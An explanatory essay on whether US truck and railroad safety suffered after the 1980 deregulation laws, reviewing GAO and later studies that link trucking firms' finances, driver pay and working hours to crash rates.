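# Truck and Railroad Safety after US Deregulation in 1980

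## What the two 1980 laws changed and what they left in place

Until 1980, the US federal government largely decided what railroads and trucking firms could charge, which freight they could carry and which routes they could use. The *Motor Carrier Act of 1980* loosened those controls for trucking, and the *Staggers Rail Act of 1980* followed for railroads in October. "Deregulation" in 1980 refers to this loosening of economic regulation, the government rules on prices, entry into the business, routes and services. Neither law repealed safety regulation, a separate body of rules on equipment, track, drivers, working hours and inspection.

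Economists, unions and safety officials have argued since 1980 over whether safety suffered anyway. The worry is that firms under competitive pressure will skimp on whatever their customers cannot easily see. The same concern comes up in other risky industries, and lately in debates about the companies that build the most capable AI models.

### How the ICC ran railroads and trucking

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which ran the old regulatory system, in 1887 to oversee railroads. Railroads at the time had built too much track. Their networks grew by more than 100,000 miles between 1870 and 1890, according to a National Academy of Sciences study of freight rail regulation. Rival lines cut their rates to win traffic and then struggled to recover the cost of their track. They tried to end the rate wars by agreeing on prices, but the agreements often broke down.

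The 1887 law and its amendments over the next sixty years made such agreements last. Competing railroads set rates together through committees called rate bureaus, which Congress eventually exempted from antitrust law. A company that wanted to enter a market had to persuade the ICC that its service met the "public convenience and necessity", and the ICC considered the economic interests of the railroads already there when it applied this test.

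Rates depended on the type of goods, with shippers of high-value products paying the most and shippers of coal, corn and wheat paying little, even where they had no other way to move their freight. A railroad could not offer one customer a deal without offering the same terms to every customer in similar circumstances, and it could not discount larger shipments. It also needed the ICC's approval to abandon a line, and the agency could refuse in order to protect customers whose low rates made the service unprofitable. This system worked only while high-value goods moved by rail. Once highways and tractor-trailers drew those goods away, the railroads were left with low-rate bulk freight and lightly used branch lines that the ICC was slow to let them close.

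Congress put trucking under the ICC in 1935. Moore, in *Trucking Deregulation*, attributes that law to lobbying by state regulators, the ICC and above all the railroads, which were losing business to trucks. GAO (1991), the audit office of Congress, adds that large trucking companies also lobbied for it. Existing trucking firms could get a certificate by documenting their past service. According to Breen (1982), in *Regulatory Reform and the Trucking Industry*, a new firm had to show that its service would meet a public need, that existing service was inadequate, and that it would not harm existing carriers. Any interested party could object, and the applicant always bore the burden of proof.

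Moore writes that in practice, between 1940 and 1980, an applicant had almost no chance of approval if anyone opposed the application. Even where no firm offered the proposed service, the ICC would turn the newcomer down if an established trucker said it wanted to provide it. Newcomers instead bought another firm's operating rights, which by the 1970s sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The ICC disliked this trade and kept the rights narrow. A firm with authority from Cleveland to Buffalo that bought rights from Buffalo to Pittsburgh had to haul freight between Cleveland and Pittsburgh through Buffalo, far off the direct route. Many firms could carry a product one way but had no authority to carry anything back.

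Trucking rates were regulated much like rail rates. Carriers filed each rate with the ICC thirty days before it took effect, competitors could read and protest it, and the ICC normally suspended a protested rate while it investigated. From 1948, truckers, like railroads, could set rates jointly without fear of antitrust law.

### The Motor Carrier Act

The 1980 trucking law kept the certificate requirement but changed the burden of proof. An applicant still had to be "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and had to offer evidence that it would serve a useful public purpose. Objectors then had to show why the application should be refused, and an existing carrier's loss of revenue was not in itself a sufficient reason.

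The number of newcomers rose quickly. Breen counts 468 grants to new firms in fiscal 1976, 1,423 in fiscal 1980 and 2,452 in the twelve months after the law passed. The fiscal 1980 figure reflects the fact that the ICC had begun to relax its entry rules in the late 1970s. A before-and-after comparison of safety that treats July 1980 as the start of deregulation therefore counts some of the deregulated period as regulated.

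As part of its fitness test, the ICC had traditionally asked whether an applicant had the right equipment and could run the service safely. Breen, who favored further deregulation, acknowledges that the commissioners of 1980 and 1981 could approve so many broad certificates only by playing down that test. A federal appeals court ruled in October 1981 that they had gone too far. So although Congress left the safety rules alone, one safety check on applicants weakened for a time.

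The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 barred the ICC from challenging a trucking rate as too high or too low if it was no more than 10 percent above the rate a year earlier, and no more than 10 percent below that rate or the rate on July 1, 1980, whichever was lower. GAO and Breen also give 10 percent as the limit on price changes without ICC review, but Moore gives 15. Moore's figure may come from a provision that let the ICC widen this range by up to 5 percentage points in a year.

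The zone's width mattered little because truckers made little use of it. They cut prices mainly by filing their own rates outside the rate bureaus. Under the old procedure, a bureau told its other members about such a filing before sending it to the ICC, which gave rivals time to match a discount before it took effect. A new ICC rule let the carrier skip this notice. Starting in 1984, the law also barred competitors from discussing or voting on rates for freight that a single carrier could haul by itself.

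Congress gave the ICC 180 days to abolish the rules that forced trucks to take detours. It also told the ICC to set up a quick procedure for trucking firms that wanted to carry more kinds of goods, serve towns along their routes or haul freight in both directions. These changes altered which roads trucks used and how often they ran empty. The law also required trucking firms to carry minimum liability insurance.

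### The Staggers Act

The U.S. Congress let railroads set any rate they chose except where they had "market dominance", meaning they faced no effective competition for the traffic. Customers in that position are called captive shippers, such as a power plant with one rail line and too much coal to bring in by truck. The ICC could still order a reasonable rate for them, but only above a threshold tied to variable cost, the part of a railroad's costs that rises and falls with traffic. The threshold began at 160 percent of variable cost. If a carload of coal added $1,000 to the railroad's costs, the ICC could not find market dominance at a rate below $1,600, provided the railroad proved its figures. The percentage rose in steps, and from October 1984 it was calculated annually and had to be between 170 and 180 percent. Later accounts, including those of the National Academy of Sciences and the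 Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, give it as 180.

The more radical change allowed a railroad and a customer to sign a private contract setting a price and level of service for that customer alone. They filed the contract with the ICC, which published only a summary without the confidential terms. Once the ICC approved a contract, neither the agency nor a court could reopen it under the rate laws. Congress limited contracts for farm and forest products to 40 percent of a railroad's cars of each major type, unless the ICC allowed more. It also told the ICC to exempt traffic from regulation altogether where shippers needed no protection from market power, and the agency soon did so for freight in boxcars and intermodal containers.

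Railroads could now close a line within months. If nobody protested within 30 days, the ICC had to approve the application, and the railroad could stop service within 75 days of filing. A contested case that went through investigation and appeal had to end within 255 days. The ICC kept its power over mergers, and railroads still had to serve anyone who asked for ordinary service outside a contract or an exemption.

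### Opposite starting positions

Trucking firms went into 1980 in good health. Breen reports an after-tax return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of the owners' capital, of 16.2 percent in 1978 and 11.9 percent in 1979 for the larger general freight carriers. Part of that came from protection, and the price of operating rights gives a way to see it. Breen treats the value V of a certificate as the stream of monopoly profits a buyer expects from it, discounted to the present:

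V = R₁/(1+r) + R₂/(1+r)² + … + Rₙ/(1+r)ⁿ

Here R is the expected monopoly profit in each year and r is the return on other investments of similar risk. A recession, such as the one in 1980, lowers R for a year or two and so reduces V somewhat. Only the end of protection lowers R in every year to about zero, which makes V about zero too. Trucking firms carried these rights on their books at $785 million in July 1980, and within a year the rights had lost virtually all their market value. This loss is better evidence that monopoly profits were ending than the fall in the firms' profits, which the recession alone could explain.

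The railroads were much less profitable. GAO's *Railroad Regulation* puts the average return on investment of the largest railroads at 2.5 percent for the 1970s. (Return on investment and return on equity are different measures, but that difference can't explain so wide a gap.) The National Academy of Sciences reports that by the late 1970s, bankrupt or bailed-out companies operated about a fifth of the industry's track. The government had merged several failed northeastern railroads into a new company, Conrail, which received more than $7 billion in federal subsidies between 1976 and 1981. In 1978 the Secretary of Transportation warned that on current trends the industry would lack "the resources necessary for safe operation" within ten years.

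Congress wrote both laws with these conditions in mind. It expected the trucking law to lower prices through competition. The stated purpose of the Staggers Act was to restore the railroads' physical plant and finances, and its findings included a capital shortfall of $16 billion to $20 billion by 1985. The trucking law was therefore likely to reduce the money available to its industry, while the Staggers Act was likely to increase it. If a carrier's finances affect its safety, the two laws should have pushed safety in opposite directions, which is the main reason to study them together.

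### The safety rules that stayed

The 1935 law had put the ICC in charge of trucking prices and truck safety, including drivers' qualifications and hours of service. In the 1960s, Congress moved the agency's safety powers over trucks and trains to the new Department of Transportation. Cutting back the ICC in 1980 therefore did not reduce the safety regulators' powers, and Congress soon expanded them.

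| Law | Main safety provisions |
|---|---|
| Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970 | Gave the Secretary of Transportation power to write rules for all areas of railroad safety, including track |
| Surface Transportation Assistance Act of 1982 | Set up federal grants to states for truck inspection and enforcement |
| Motor Carrier Safety Act of 1984 | Directed the Department of Transportation to set safety fitness standards for carriers, and to identify weaker state rules so that federal rules could override them |
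| Commercial Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1986 | Limited drivers to one state license, so that they could not hide a bad record behind a second; required road tests, written tests and a blood-alcohol limit |

The 1982 law that toughened enforcement also, according to GAO, required states to admit bigger trucks: single trailers up to 48 feet long, pairs of trailers up to 28 feet each, and total weights up to 80,000 pounds on interstate highways. Truck accidents in the 1980s therefore reflect the combined effects of freer competition, tougher enforcement and larger vehicles, which cannot be separated using national totals.

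### What the critics predicted

Critics of deregulation expected more accidents. Moses and Savage (1988), in *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, summarized their case after a conference at Northwestern University on trucking and airlines. GAO later worked out a similar chain of reasoning for trucking in more detail. Between them they describe these routes from competition to accidents:

- Lower profits lead a firm to put off maintenance, keep old trucks longer and spend less on training and safety management.
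- Lower pay drives experienced drivers out of the industry and brings in younger, less capable ones. Drivers paid by the mile or the load can also protect their income by speeding or by working past the legal limit, and tight schedules push them the same way.
- New firms arrive with inexperienced managers, cheaper staff and old equipment that they do not maintain.
- Firms turn to larger, heavier trucks, some with more than one trailer.

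Each of these arguments can fail at more than one point. A firm that is losing money may still maintain its trucks because crashes drive customers away. GAO notes that it deliberately left such restraints out of its model. Inspectors, insurers and courts may also catch unsafe firms that customers miss. Moses and Savage object, in their discussion of airlines, that some carriers also lost money under regulation, so financial pressure did not begin with deregulation.

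The critics' list also omits effects that don't depend on carelessness. Cheaper trucking may put more trucks on the road, which can mean more crashes even if drivers are as careful as before. The financial argument is reversed for railroads, because a company that earns more can afford to repair its track, although investors may later press a profitable railroad to cut costs too.

### Accident rates and exposure

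Researchers divide accidents by exposure, the amount of activity that could lead to an accident, to distinguish the effect of more traffic from that of worse driving. Exposure is usually measured in miles driven for trucks and in miles that trains run for railroads. Suppose a group of trucking firms has 100 crashes in 50 million miles, a rate of 2.0 per million miles. Some years later it has 120 crashes in 80 million miles, a rate of 1.5. Crashes have risen by 20 percent but the rate has fallen by 25 percent, so other drivers on those roads face more truck crashes in total even though the trucks are safer per mile. The rate is the better guide to whether firms are neglecting safety.

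GAO cites an analysis in which heavy trucks had 26 percent more accidents in 1986 than in 1982, although their accident rate per mile kept falling, as it had for years. It also cites a congressional study, based on police reports, in which accidents grew slightly faster than truck mileage between 1981 and 1986, so the rate rose slightly. GAO considered both the counts of less serious accidents and the mileage estimates open to question.

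Data on individual firms were even more limited. The Department of Transportation collected accident reports from carriers but did not routinely collect their mileage, so it could not calculate accident rates for most firms. When GAO urged it to collect mileage, the department objected to the cost and argued that mileage is of limited use without details such as the type of road. The second objection has some merit, because a firm that runs mostly on rural interstates will tend to have a lower accident rate than an equally careful firm on more dangerous roads.

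## Financially weak trucking firms and their crash rates

Preventing crashes costs a trucking firm money. It has to replace worn brakes and tires, train its drivers, check their logbooks and take trucks off the road for repairs. A sensible firm fixes the worst problems first, so each further dollar prevents fewer crashes than the one before. A firm that counts only its own costs will keep spending until another dollar on safety would save it less than a dollar in accident costs.

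Let s be what the firm spends on safety in a year, N(s) the number of crashes it can expect at that level of spending, and L the average cost of a crash to the firm, including repairs, claims and lost customers. The firm's total cost is

s + N(s) × L

and this total is lowest where

−N′(s) × L = 1

Here −N′(s) is the number of crashes (a tiny fraction of one) that one more dollar prevents.

Here is an example with invented figures. A firm's trucks drive 10 million miles a year, each crash costs the firm L = $40,000, and spending s dollars on safety results in N(s) = 4,000,000/s crashes. If the firm spends $300,000 on safety, it will have about 13.3 crashes and a total cost of $833,000. At $400,000 it will have 10 crashes and a total cost of $800,000. At $500,000 it will have 8 crashes, but the total rises to $820,000. Total cost is lowest at $400,000, the square root of 4,000,000 × L.

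Crashes also hurt other people on the road, and the firm may never pay for much of that harm. If the average crash costs the firm and everyone else a total of $90,000, society would be best off if the firm spent $600,000 on safety and had 6.7 crashes. So even a financially healthy firm would spend too little on safety, with or without economic regulation, unless it had to pay more of the full cost of its crashes.

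### Why a weak firm might spend less

A firm pays for brakes today, but it may not pay for a crash until the claim settles years later. Suppose its managers think it has only a 64 percent chance of still being in business by then. That lowers the firm's expected cost from a $40,000 crash to $25,600. Under the same square-root rule, it spends $320,000 on safety and has 12.5 crashes a year, a quarter more crashes than before.

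Limited liability has a similar effect on a firm with little capital, because its owners can lose only what they have put into it. Suppose 99 crashes in 100 cost $20,000 each and the hundredth costs $2.02 million, which again averages $40,000. A firm with only $580,000 to lose pays that much for the hundredth crash and leaves the victims to bear the rest. Its average cost per crash is then also $25,600, so it too spends $320,000 and has 12.5 crashes. The liability insurance that the Motor Carrier Act required should reduce this problem, provided insurers charge dangerous firms more.

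Short-sightedness matters for spending that pays off slowly. Say a $10,000 training course would save a firm $4,000 in crash costs in each of the next three years. A firm that can borrow at 8 percent values those savings at

4,000/1.08 + 4,000/1.08² + 4,000/1.08³ ≈ $10,300

and buys the course. A firm that has to pay 25 percent for money, or whose managers care that much more about this year than next, values them at about $7,800 and does not. A firm can also save money by cutting maintenance now, while its customers will take some time to notice that its trucks have become less reliable.

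But the fear of losing customers gives firms a reason to prevent crashes. Research summarized by Moses and Savage found that an airline lost demand worth about one-sixtieth of a year's revenue after a serious accident. For a trucking firm with $15 million in revenue, a similar loss would be $250,000, far more than the $40,000 in the example. The loss may be smaller in trucking, because passengers hear about plane crashes, while a factory that ships by truck may never hear about a wreck that involved someone else's freight. Still, a struggling firm that depends on one large customer might even become more careful. There are good theoretical reasons to expect weak firms to crash more, but they are not conclusive.

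### The GAO study

GAO looked for a link between trucking firms' finances and their accident rates in data from the first years after deregulation. The Department of Transportation's safety audits recorded each audited firm's accidents and mileage over the previous 365 days, which gave an accident rate for each firm. The ICC collected detailed financial reports from trucking firms with revenue above $1 million a year. GAO found 603 firms that had an audit between 1984 and 1986 and had also filed usable financial reports. It had financial figures from two years before the accident data for 537 of them.

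The two-year gap was partly for convenience. The audit periods did not match calendar years, so with a one-year gap some of the financial and accident periods would have overlapped. With a longer gap, the financial data for some firms would have come from before deregulation.

GAO calculated 13 financial ratios for these firms. For each ratio, it sorted the firms into five groups of roughly equal size and divided each group's total accidents by its total truck miles. It pooled the firms because small firms' accident rates fluctuate widely. A firm whose trucks drive 500,000 miles a year has a rate of zero with no accidents and 2.0 per million miles if a drunk driver hits one of its trucks. At a firm with 100 accidents in 100 million miles, one more accident raises the rate only from 1.00 to 1.01.

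The clearest result came from return on equity.

| Return on equity two years earlier | Firms | Accidents | Million miles | Accidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.3 percent or more | 100 | 2,110 | 1,466 | 1.44 |
| Between that and a 7 percent profit | 102 | 2,069 | 1,954 | 1.06 |
| 7 to 14 percent | 98 | 1,313 | 1,388 | 0.95 |
| 14 to 26 percent | 99 | 1,586 | 1,446 | 1.10 |
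| Above 26 percent | 101 | 1,673 | 1,510 | 1.11 |
| All firms | 500 | 8,751 | 7,764 | 1.13 |

The firms that lost money had an accident rate 27 percent above the rate for the whole sample, which includes those firms. Their rate was 36 percent higher than that of the other four groups combined.

Chance variation in the number of accidents is unlikely to explain these differences. If accidents happen independently, a count of 2,110 will typically vary by about 46 (its square root), or 2 percent. A few large, dangerous firms are a more plausible explanation, because a pooled rate gives the most weight to the firms that drive the most. The largest 179 of the 603 firms drove about 80 percent of the miles. GAO did not test the differences for statistical significance, reasoning that the sample was not random and the results would not generalize to the industry.

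### The results that do not fit

GAO focused on the seven financial ratios with the simplest patterns, which it picked by counting how often the five groups' accident rates crossed the overall average. For each ratio, the table shows accidents per million miles for each fifth of firms, from the financially weakest to the strongest.

| Measure | Weakest | Second | Third | Fourth | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
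| Return on equity | 1.44 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Operating ratio | 1.38 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| Net profit margin | 1.28 | 1.37 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Return on capital | 1.32 | 1.22 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Return on transportation investment | 1.35 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Long-term debt to equity | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| Cash flow to current liabilities | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.26 |

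The top five rows all measure profitability, so they are closer to one finding than to five. Unprofitable firms had high accident rates on all five measures, but GAO slightly overstated the pattern when it wrote that the least profitable firms had the highest accident rate however it measured profit. On net profit margin, firms near break-even had a higher rate than firms with clear losses.

The most profitable firms also had more accidents than firms with middling profits, which gives the rates a lopsided U-shape. GAO explained that a firm may neglect safety when it is "either short of money or short of time". The spending model can also explain this pattern. When business is good, a firm loses more revenue while a truck is in the repair shop, so safety costs it more than the cash price. If a dollar's worth of safety costs a busy firm about $1.56 once lost revenue is included, the firm in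 the earlier example would again buy only $320,000 worth and have 12.5 crashes.

Part of the U-shape could be an artifact of how the ratios are calculated. A firm that has lost nearly all its capital will show a very high return on equity as soon as it makes a small profit, so the top group may include some very weak firms. GAO acknowledged that its highest categories probably contained more error for this reason. But the higher accident rate among the most profitable firms is probably partly real. The operating ratio divides by revenue, which is rarely close to zero, and the firms with the best operating ratios (94 or below) still had 1.26 accidents per million miles.

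Firms with the most cash coming in relative to their short-term debts had the highest accident rate, the opposite of what would be expected if financial weakness led to crashes. GAO had no explanation. The way cash flow is calculated doesn't explain the result either. Cash flow includes depreciation, so it is higher at firms that own a lot of trucks, but firms that owned their trucks had fewer accidents than those that relied most on leased trucks and outside drivers.

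The debt figures are also hard to interpret. Firms with no long-term debt had a very low rate of 0.78, as one would expect if debt reduces spending on safety. But among firms that had borrowed, those with the least debt had the highest rate and those with the most debt had the lowest.

GAO also tested a formula that other researchers had designed to predict trucking bankruptcies, which combines five ratios into one score. The firms rated closest to bankruptcy had 1.08 accidents per million miles, and those rated safest from bankruptcy had 1.09. If the danger comes mainly from managers who expect their firms to fail before accident claims come due, the score should have identified dangerous firms better than a simple profit figure, but it did not identify them at all. Low profits may affect safety more through tight budgets than through managers' expectations of bankruptcy, although the score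 may also just be a poor measure.

In its comments on GAO's draft, the Department of Transportation called the profit results ambiguous and the cash-flow and debt results counterintuitive. It also pointed out that small firms often pay out their profits as salaries to the owner's family, which makes a healthy business look weak. GAO replied that it wanted an early-warning system, and that an indicator can give useful warnings without being a cause of accidents. This is a fair defense of the study's original purpose, but such an indicator is less useful for determining whether competition made trucking more dangerous.

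### Later studies of profits and safety

Moses and Savage describe two other studies from the 1980s. Chow found that trucking firms close to bankruptcy spent relatively less on safety, but Moses and Savage cautioned that this did not show that these firms had worse accident records. Bruning (1987) studied accidents directly and found that a 10 percent improvement in a firm's return on investment (for example, from 10 percent to 11 percent) was associated with a 3 percent lower accident rate. For a firm at GAO's average of 1.13 accidents per million miles, a 3 percent lower rate would be about 1.10. Moses and Savage noted that the result was statistically significant but that the work had some statistical deficiencies.

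A larger federal study had mixed results. Corsi, Barnard and Gibney (2002), in *Motor Carrier Industry Profile*, matched the government's safety records for about 700 trucking firms with the firms' annual financial reports. In the 18 months before September 2000, 656 of these firms had a compliance review, which is a government audit of safety management and records. Reviewers rated 553 firms satisfactory and 103 conditional or unsatisfactory.

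Firms with satisfactory ratings had an average operating ratio of 97. The other firms averaged 104, meaning that on average they lost money on operations. Return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of everything the firm owns, averaged plus 5 percent for the satisfactory firms and minus 2 percent for the rest. A difference in operating ratios this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100. For return on assets, the figure is about 8 in 100, above the usual cutoff of 5.

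Corsi and colleagues found that trucking firms' financial performance was related to their safety ratings but barely related to their crashes. The correlation between operating ratio and the government's accident score was 0.032, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. For return on assets, it was −0.064. More profitable firms had better scores, as expected, but return on assets accounted for only about 0.4 percent of the differences in firms' scores.

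Money-losing firms may have let their records and procedures slip without crashing much more often. The method may also have missed the pattern. A correlation measures how closely data follow a straight line, so it can be near zero for a U-shape like the one in GAO's data, even if both the weakest and the most profitable firms are dangerous. The firms with poor ratings were also smaller on average, with 106 trucks against 255, and made longer trips. A simple comparison of averages can't separate the effects of size and trip length from the effect of financial condition.

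Britto, Corsi and Grimm (2010), in *The Relationship between Motor Carrier Financial Performance and Safety Performance*, used the same kinds of records as earlier work but better methods. They studied 657 firms using a regression method suited to counts such as crashes, where many firms have few and some have a lot, and compared finances in one year with safety in a later year. Firms in a stronger financial position had significantly better safety afterward. This is probably the best support for GAO's main finding, although it is not fully independent of the 2002 study, since both used the same government safety database.

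Corsi still listed the safety of unprofitable carriers among the field's continuing issues in *Retrospective Analysis of Motor Carrier Safety Under Economic Deregulation*, a 2012 talk at Northwestern University. He saw no direct link between deregulation and greater risk, but he credited government monitoring with addressing the safety problems of firms in financial distress.

### Do weak finances cause crashes?

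Together, these studies make it fairly likely that unprofitable trucking firms have somewhat worse safety records, but it is much harder to show that a lack of money is the reason.

Bad management, rather than a lack of money, could explain why financially weak firms crash more. A manager who loses track of costs may also lose track of brake inspections, and such a firm would keep crashing even if it had more money. The type of business could also explain the link. In GAO's sample, firms that hauled full truckloads of general freight had 1.28 accidents per million miles, while firms that combined many customers' smaller shipments had 1.02. If truckload firms were also less profitable, weak firms would have more accidents simply because more of them were truckload firms. GAO had too few firms to sort them by both finances and type of business.

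Crashes also cost money, so they may cause financial weakness rather than result from it. If the firm in the earlier example, with $15 million in revenue and 10 crashes, had a quarter more crashes, it would pay another $100,000, or 0.7 percent of revenue. That would raise its operating ratio by 0.7 points. The middle groups in GAO's comparison of operating ratios were only two points wide, so an increase of this size could push some firms into a weaker group. The effect is probably too small to explain the whole pattern, unless crashes cost firms much more than the example assumes.

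GAO and Britto and colleagues both measured firms' finances before their safety, so the crashes they counted can't have caused the earlier losses. This time gap protects against reverse causation only if a firm's crash rate changes a good deal from year to year. If a firm that lost money in 1983 was already crashing often, those crashes may have caused the loss, and the firm may have kept crashing at a similar rate in 1985.

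In fact, it changes rather little. The National Academies' *Analysis of Carrier-Level Safety Data* (2024) covers 1,365 trucking firms, nearly all of them with 100 or more trucks, from 2009 to 2022. It splits the variation in their safety records into lasting differences between firms and changes within each firm over time:

Share due to lasting differences = variance between firms / (variance between firms + variance within firms)

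If one firm averages 2 crashes per 100 trucks and another averages 8, and each firm's rate in any period is 1 above or below its average, the variance between the firms is 9 and the variance within them is 1. Lasting differences between the firms then make up 90 percent of the total variance. For the real firms, the share was above 70 percent for each of three types of crash (fatal crashes, crashes with injuries and crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away), so firms with high crash rates mostly continued to have them.

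That leaves less than 30 percent for everything that changes within a firm from one two-year period to the next, including its profits. Weak finances could still matter more than this suggests, because financial weakness that persists for a decade would count as a lasting difference between firms. Some firms also drive on more dangerous roads year after year, and the split does not separate the effect of those roads from that of carelessness. But the result makes it hard to believe that ordinary ups and downs in profit explain most of the difference between safe and dangerous trucking firms.

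The natural test is to compare each firm with itself:

crash rate of firm i in year t = a(i) + c(t) + b × finances of firm i in year t−1 + error

The term a(i) accounts for everything permanent about the firm, such as its usual routes or chronically careless management. The term c(t) accounts for whatever affects all firms in a given year, such as bad weather or a new safety rule. The coefficient b measures how a firm's crash rate changes after its own finances change. GAO could not estimate b because it had only one accident figure for each firm. The National Academies had repeated safety records but did not include profits among the explanations they tested. Even a good estimate of b could be misleading if a firm hired a bad manager partway through the period, since the manager could reduce both profits and safety.

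Another difficulty is that government auditors in the 1980s did not choose firms at random. If they mainly chose firms with bad records, the safest firms would be missing from GAO's sample. Depending on how they chose, this could shrink or exaggerate the gap between weak and healthy firms. GAO thought it had probably underestimated the effect of finances, because its sample had few very small firms and no firms that had entered the industry since 1980, and other researchers considered such firms the most dangerous.

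GAO's data also omit firms that had already closed, since a firm that failed in 1983 could not be in a sample of firms audited in 1985. *Survival of the Fittest or the Fattest* (1998) finds that trucking firms with heavy debts before deregulation were less likely to survive it. The highly indebted firms that GAO did observe had managed to carry their debts, which might explain why they did not look especially dangerous. GAO also could not calculate a return on equity for firms that owed more than they owned, and limited liability should matter most for those firms.

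### Freight prices and drivers' hours

Freight prices allow a cleaner test of part of the argument because no single driver can change them. In *The effect of firm size, asset ownership, and market prices*, Scott and Nyaga (2019) linked millions of inspections of drivers' logbooks from 2012 to 2015 to the prices for one-off truckloads at the same time and place. Drivers who worked for themselves deliberately broke the hours-of-service rules 34 percent more often when prices were at their highest than at their lowest.

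Innocent paperwork mistakes did not become more common when prices rose. Stricter or more frequent inspections would probably have uncovered more of these mistakes as well as more deliberate violations, which suggests that drivers were responding to financial incentives.

The response to prices also depended on who owned the truck. Drivers who owned their trucks responded even when they worked for a large firm, but drivers of trucks owned by a large firm did not. The usual explanation is that the driver of a company truck gains less from an extra load and has less freedom to take it.

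This supports GAO's idea that firms can be short of time as well as money. It also complicates the critics' case against deregulation, because they worried about low prices, while high prices led independent drivers to commit more violations. The study measured violations, not crashes, so it does not show how many accidents the extra hours caused.

### The freight downturn after 2022

The recent downturn in American trucking put many firms under the kind of pressure the critics had in mind. In *Experts weigh in on distress, bankruptcies in trucking*, Donoghue (2025) counted more than 30 trucking companies that filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy between the start of April and early September 2025. The industry's operating costs had risen 37.3 percent in four years.

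Maintenance seems to have suffered. FleetOwner's *Despite the noise, well-positioned carriers should be optimistic about freight in 2025* quoted a warning from Bob Costello, chief economist of the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade group, that some fleets were cutting costs, such as maintenance, in ways that would cause long-term problems. Some firms with growing debts could not afford new trucks. FreightWaves' *SONAR Sitrep* reported in May 2026 that squeezed profit margins had led firms to put off maintenance on a wide scale. Inspectors were barring 21.6 percent of the vehicles they checked from the road until they were repaired.

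The 21.6 percent figure is not strong evidence on its own. It would have to be higher than before the downturn, and inspectors do not choose trucks at random. Changes in enforcement can also outweigh any effect of finances on other violation counts. FleetOwner's *Trucking capacity reached a bottom; 2026 just needs better freight demand* reports that violations of the English-language rule for drivers rose sharply in the second half of 2025 after a presidential order. Only 14 drivers had been taken off the road under the rule in 2023 and 2024 combined.

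By the spring of 2026, prices for one-off loads in ordinary and refrigerated trailers had risen for nine months in a row, and the price for flatbed trucks reached a record $2.78 a mile in May, according to Transport Topics' *The Freight Market Has Finally Turned*. If Scott and Nyaga's result still holds, higher prices will tempt independent drivers to work longer hours, some of them in trucks that missed repairs during the lean years. Electronic logbooks, which became mandatory after the period Scott and Nyaga studied, may make it harder for drivers to work the extra hours.

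### How much the gap could matter

GAO's figures give a rough upper limit on how much financial weakness could have raised accidents in its sample. The 100 money-losing firms had 2,110 accidents. If they had had the same accident rate as the other 400 firms, 1.05 per million miles, they would have had about 1,550, and accidents in the whole sample would have been 6 percent lower. This calculation assumes that a lack of money explains the whole gap between the two groups, so the effect would be smaller if bad management explains part of it. The effect could be larger in an industry with more failing or very small firms than GAO's sample had.

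Competition could therefore make some firms more dangerous without much effect on the national accident rate. A general fall in profits would not necessarily raise accidents either. Moses and Savage report that the average operating ratio of the 20 largest trucking firms rose from 94.0 in 1980 to 96.4 in 1985, so their average operating profit fell from 6.0 to 3.6 cents per dollar of revenue. But the firms in GAO's sample with operating ratios between 94 and 98 had the fewest accidents. The high rates began at around 98, where firms were barely breaking even. The effect on safety should depend on how many firms competition pushed to that point and how much of the driving they did. GAO had no comparable data from before 1980, and it said that its study could not measure the effect of deregulation.

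## Driver pay, working hours and fatigue

Fuel and labor make up most of a trucking firm's costs, so a firm that has to lower its prices will look to cut its drivers' pay. GAO reasoned that pay cuts could then lead to crashes by causing experienced drivers to quit or by pushing the rest to speed and work too long.

Freight prices fell. According to Moses and Savage, trucking firms that worked under contract to particular customers earned 1.33 percent less per ton-mile each year from 1977 to 1980, after inflation, and 3.99 percent less each year from 1980 to 1984.

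### Wages after 1980

Before 1980, trucking firms had little reason to resist union wage demands because the ICC readily granted rate increases to cover higher costs, so customers paid for the raises. After 1980, a firm that gave its drivers a large raise could lose freight to new firms, which tended to hire nonunion drivers for less.

Moses and Savage report that real wages in trucking rose by 0.5 percent a year between 1970 and 1980 and fell by 3 percent a year between 1980 and 1985. The total decline over those five years was about 14 percent. Deregulation was probably not the only cause, since there was also a recession in the early 1980s. But drivers' pay also fell relative to other workers' pay. GAO cites a survey of trucking that competed with railroads, in which the pay per mile of nonunion company drivers (employees who drive the firm's trucks) rose 17 percent from 1981 to 1988,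 while average hourly earnings in the whole economy rose 28 percent.

The decline continued well beyond the 1980s. In *Paying for Safety*, a study for the federal truck safety agency, Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo (2002) describe two decades of falling real pay and shrinking pensions. Only 9 percent of the long-distance drivers they surveyed in the late 1990s belonged to a union, although the survey probably missed some union members because they stop less often at truck stops. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* (2024) put the median long-haul driver's pay at $50,000 a year, in 2012 dollars, for a 62-hour week, or about $15.50 an hour for someone who works every week of the year.

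Lower wages may take years to reduce the quality of drivers. GAO pointed out that older drivers may stay because their skills are of little use elsewhere, while fewer beginners join. The average driver would then become more experienced for some years before quality fell. Moses and Savage reported research showing that the quality of new recruits was already falling by 1987, but they expected the decline to be temporary because firms would fire the worst recruits and wages would rise until better ones applied.

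The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) found that turnover remained high at long-distance truckload firms. It cites a study of 12,038 drivers at one large firm, where only a quarter stayed for the full three years. Those who stayed were 65 percent less likely to have a reportable crash than those who quit. Familiarity with the job may have made them safer, but careful drivers may also be more likely to stay.

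### Pay by the mile

Most long-distance drivers earn a fixed rate per mile, and many earn nothing while they load, unload or wait at a warehouse. Belzer and colleagues estimated that drivers at truckload firms did 3.6 hours of unpaid work on an average trip of about 900 miles. Federal overtime law exempts truckers. Land Line's *Increasing driver pay can lead to fewer traffic deaths* (2024) says that unpaid waiting became a major problem only after deregulation, though it gives no figures from before 1980.

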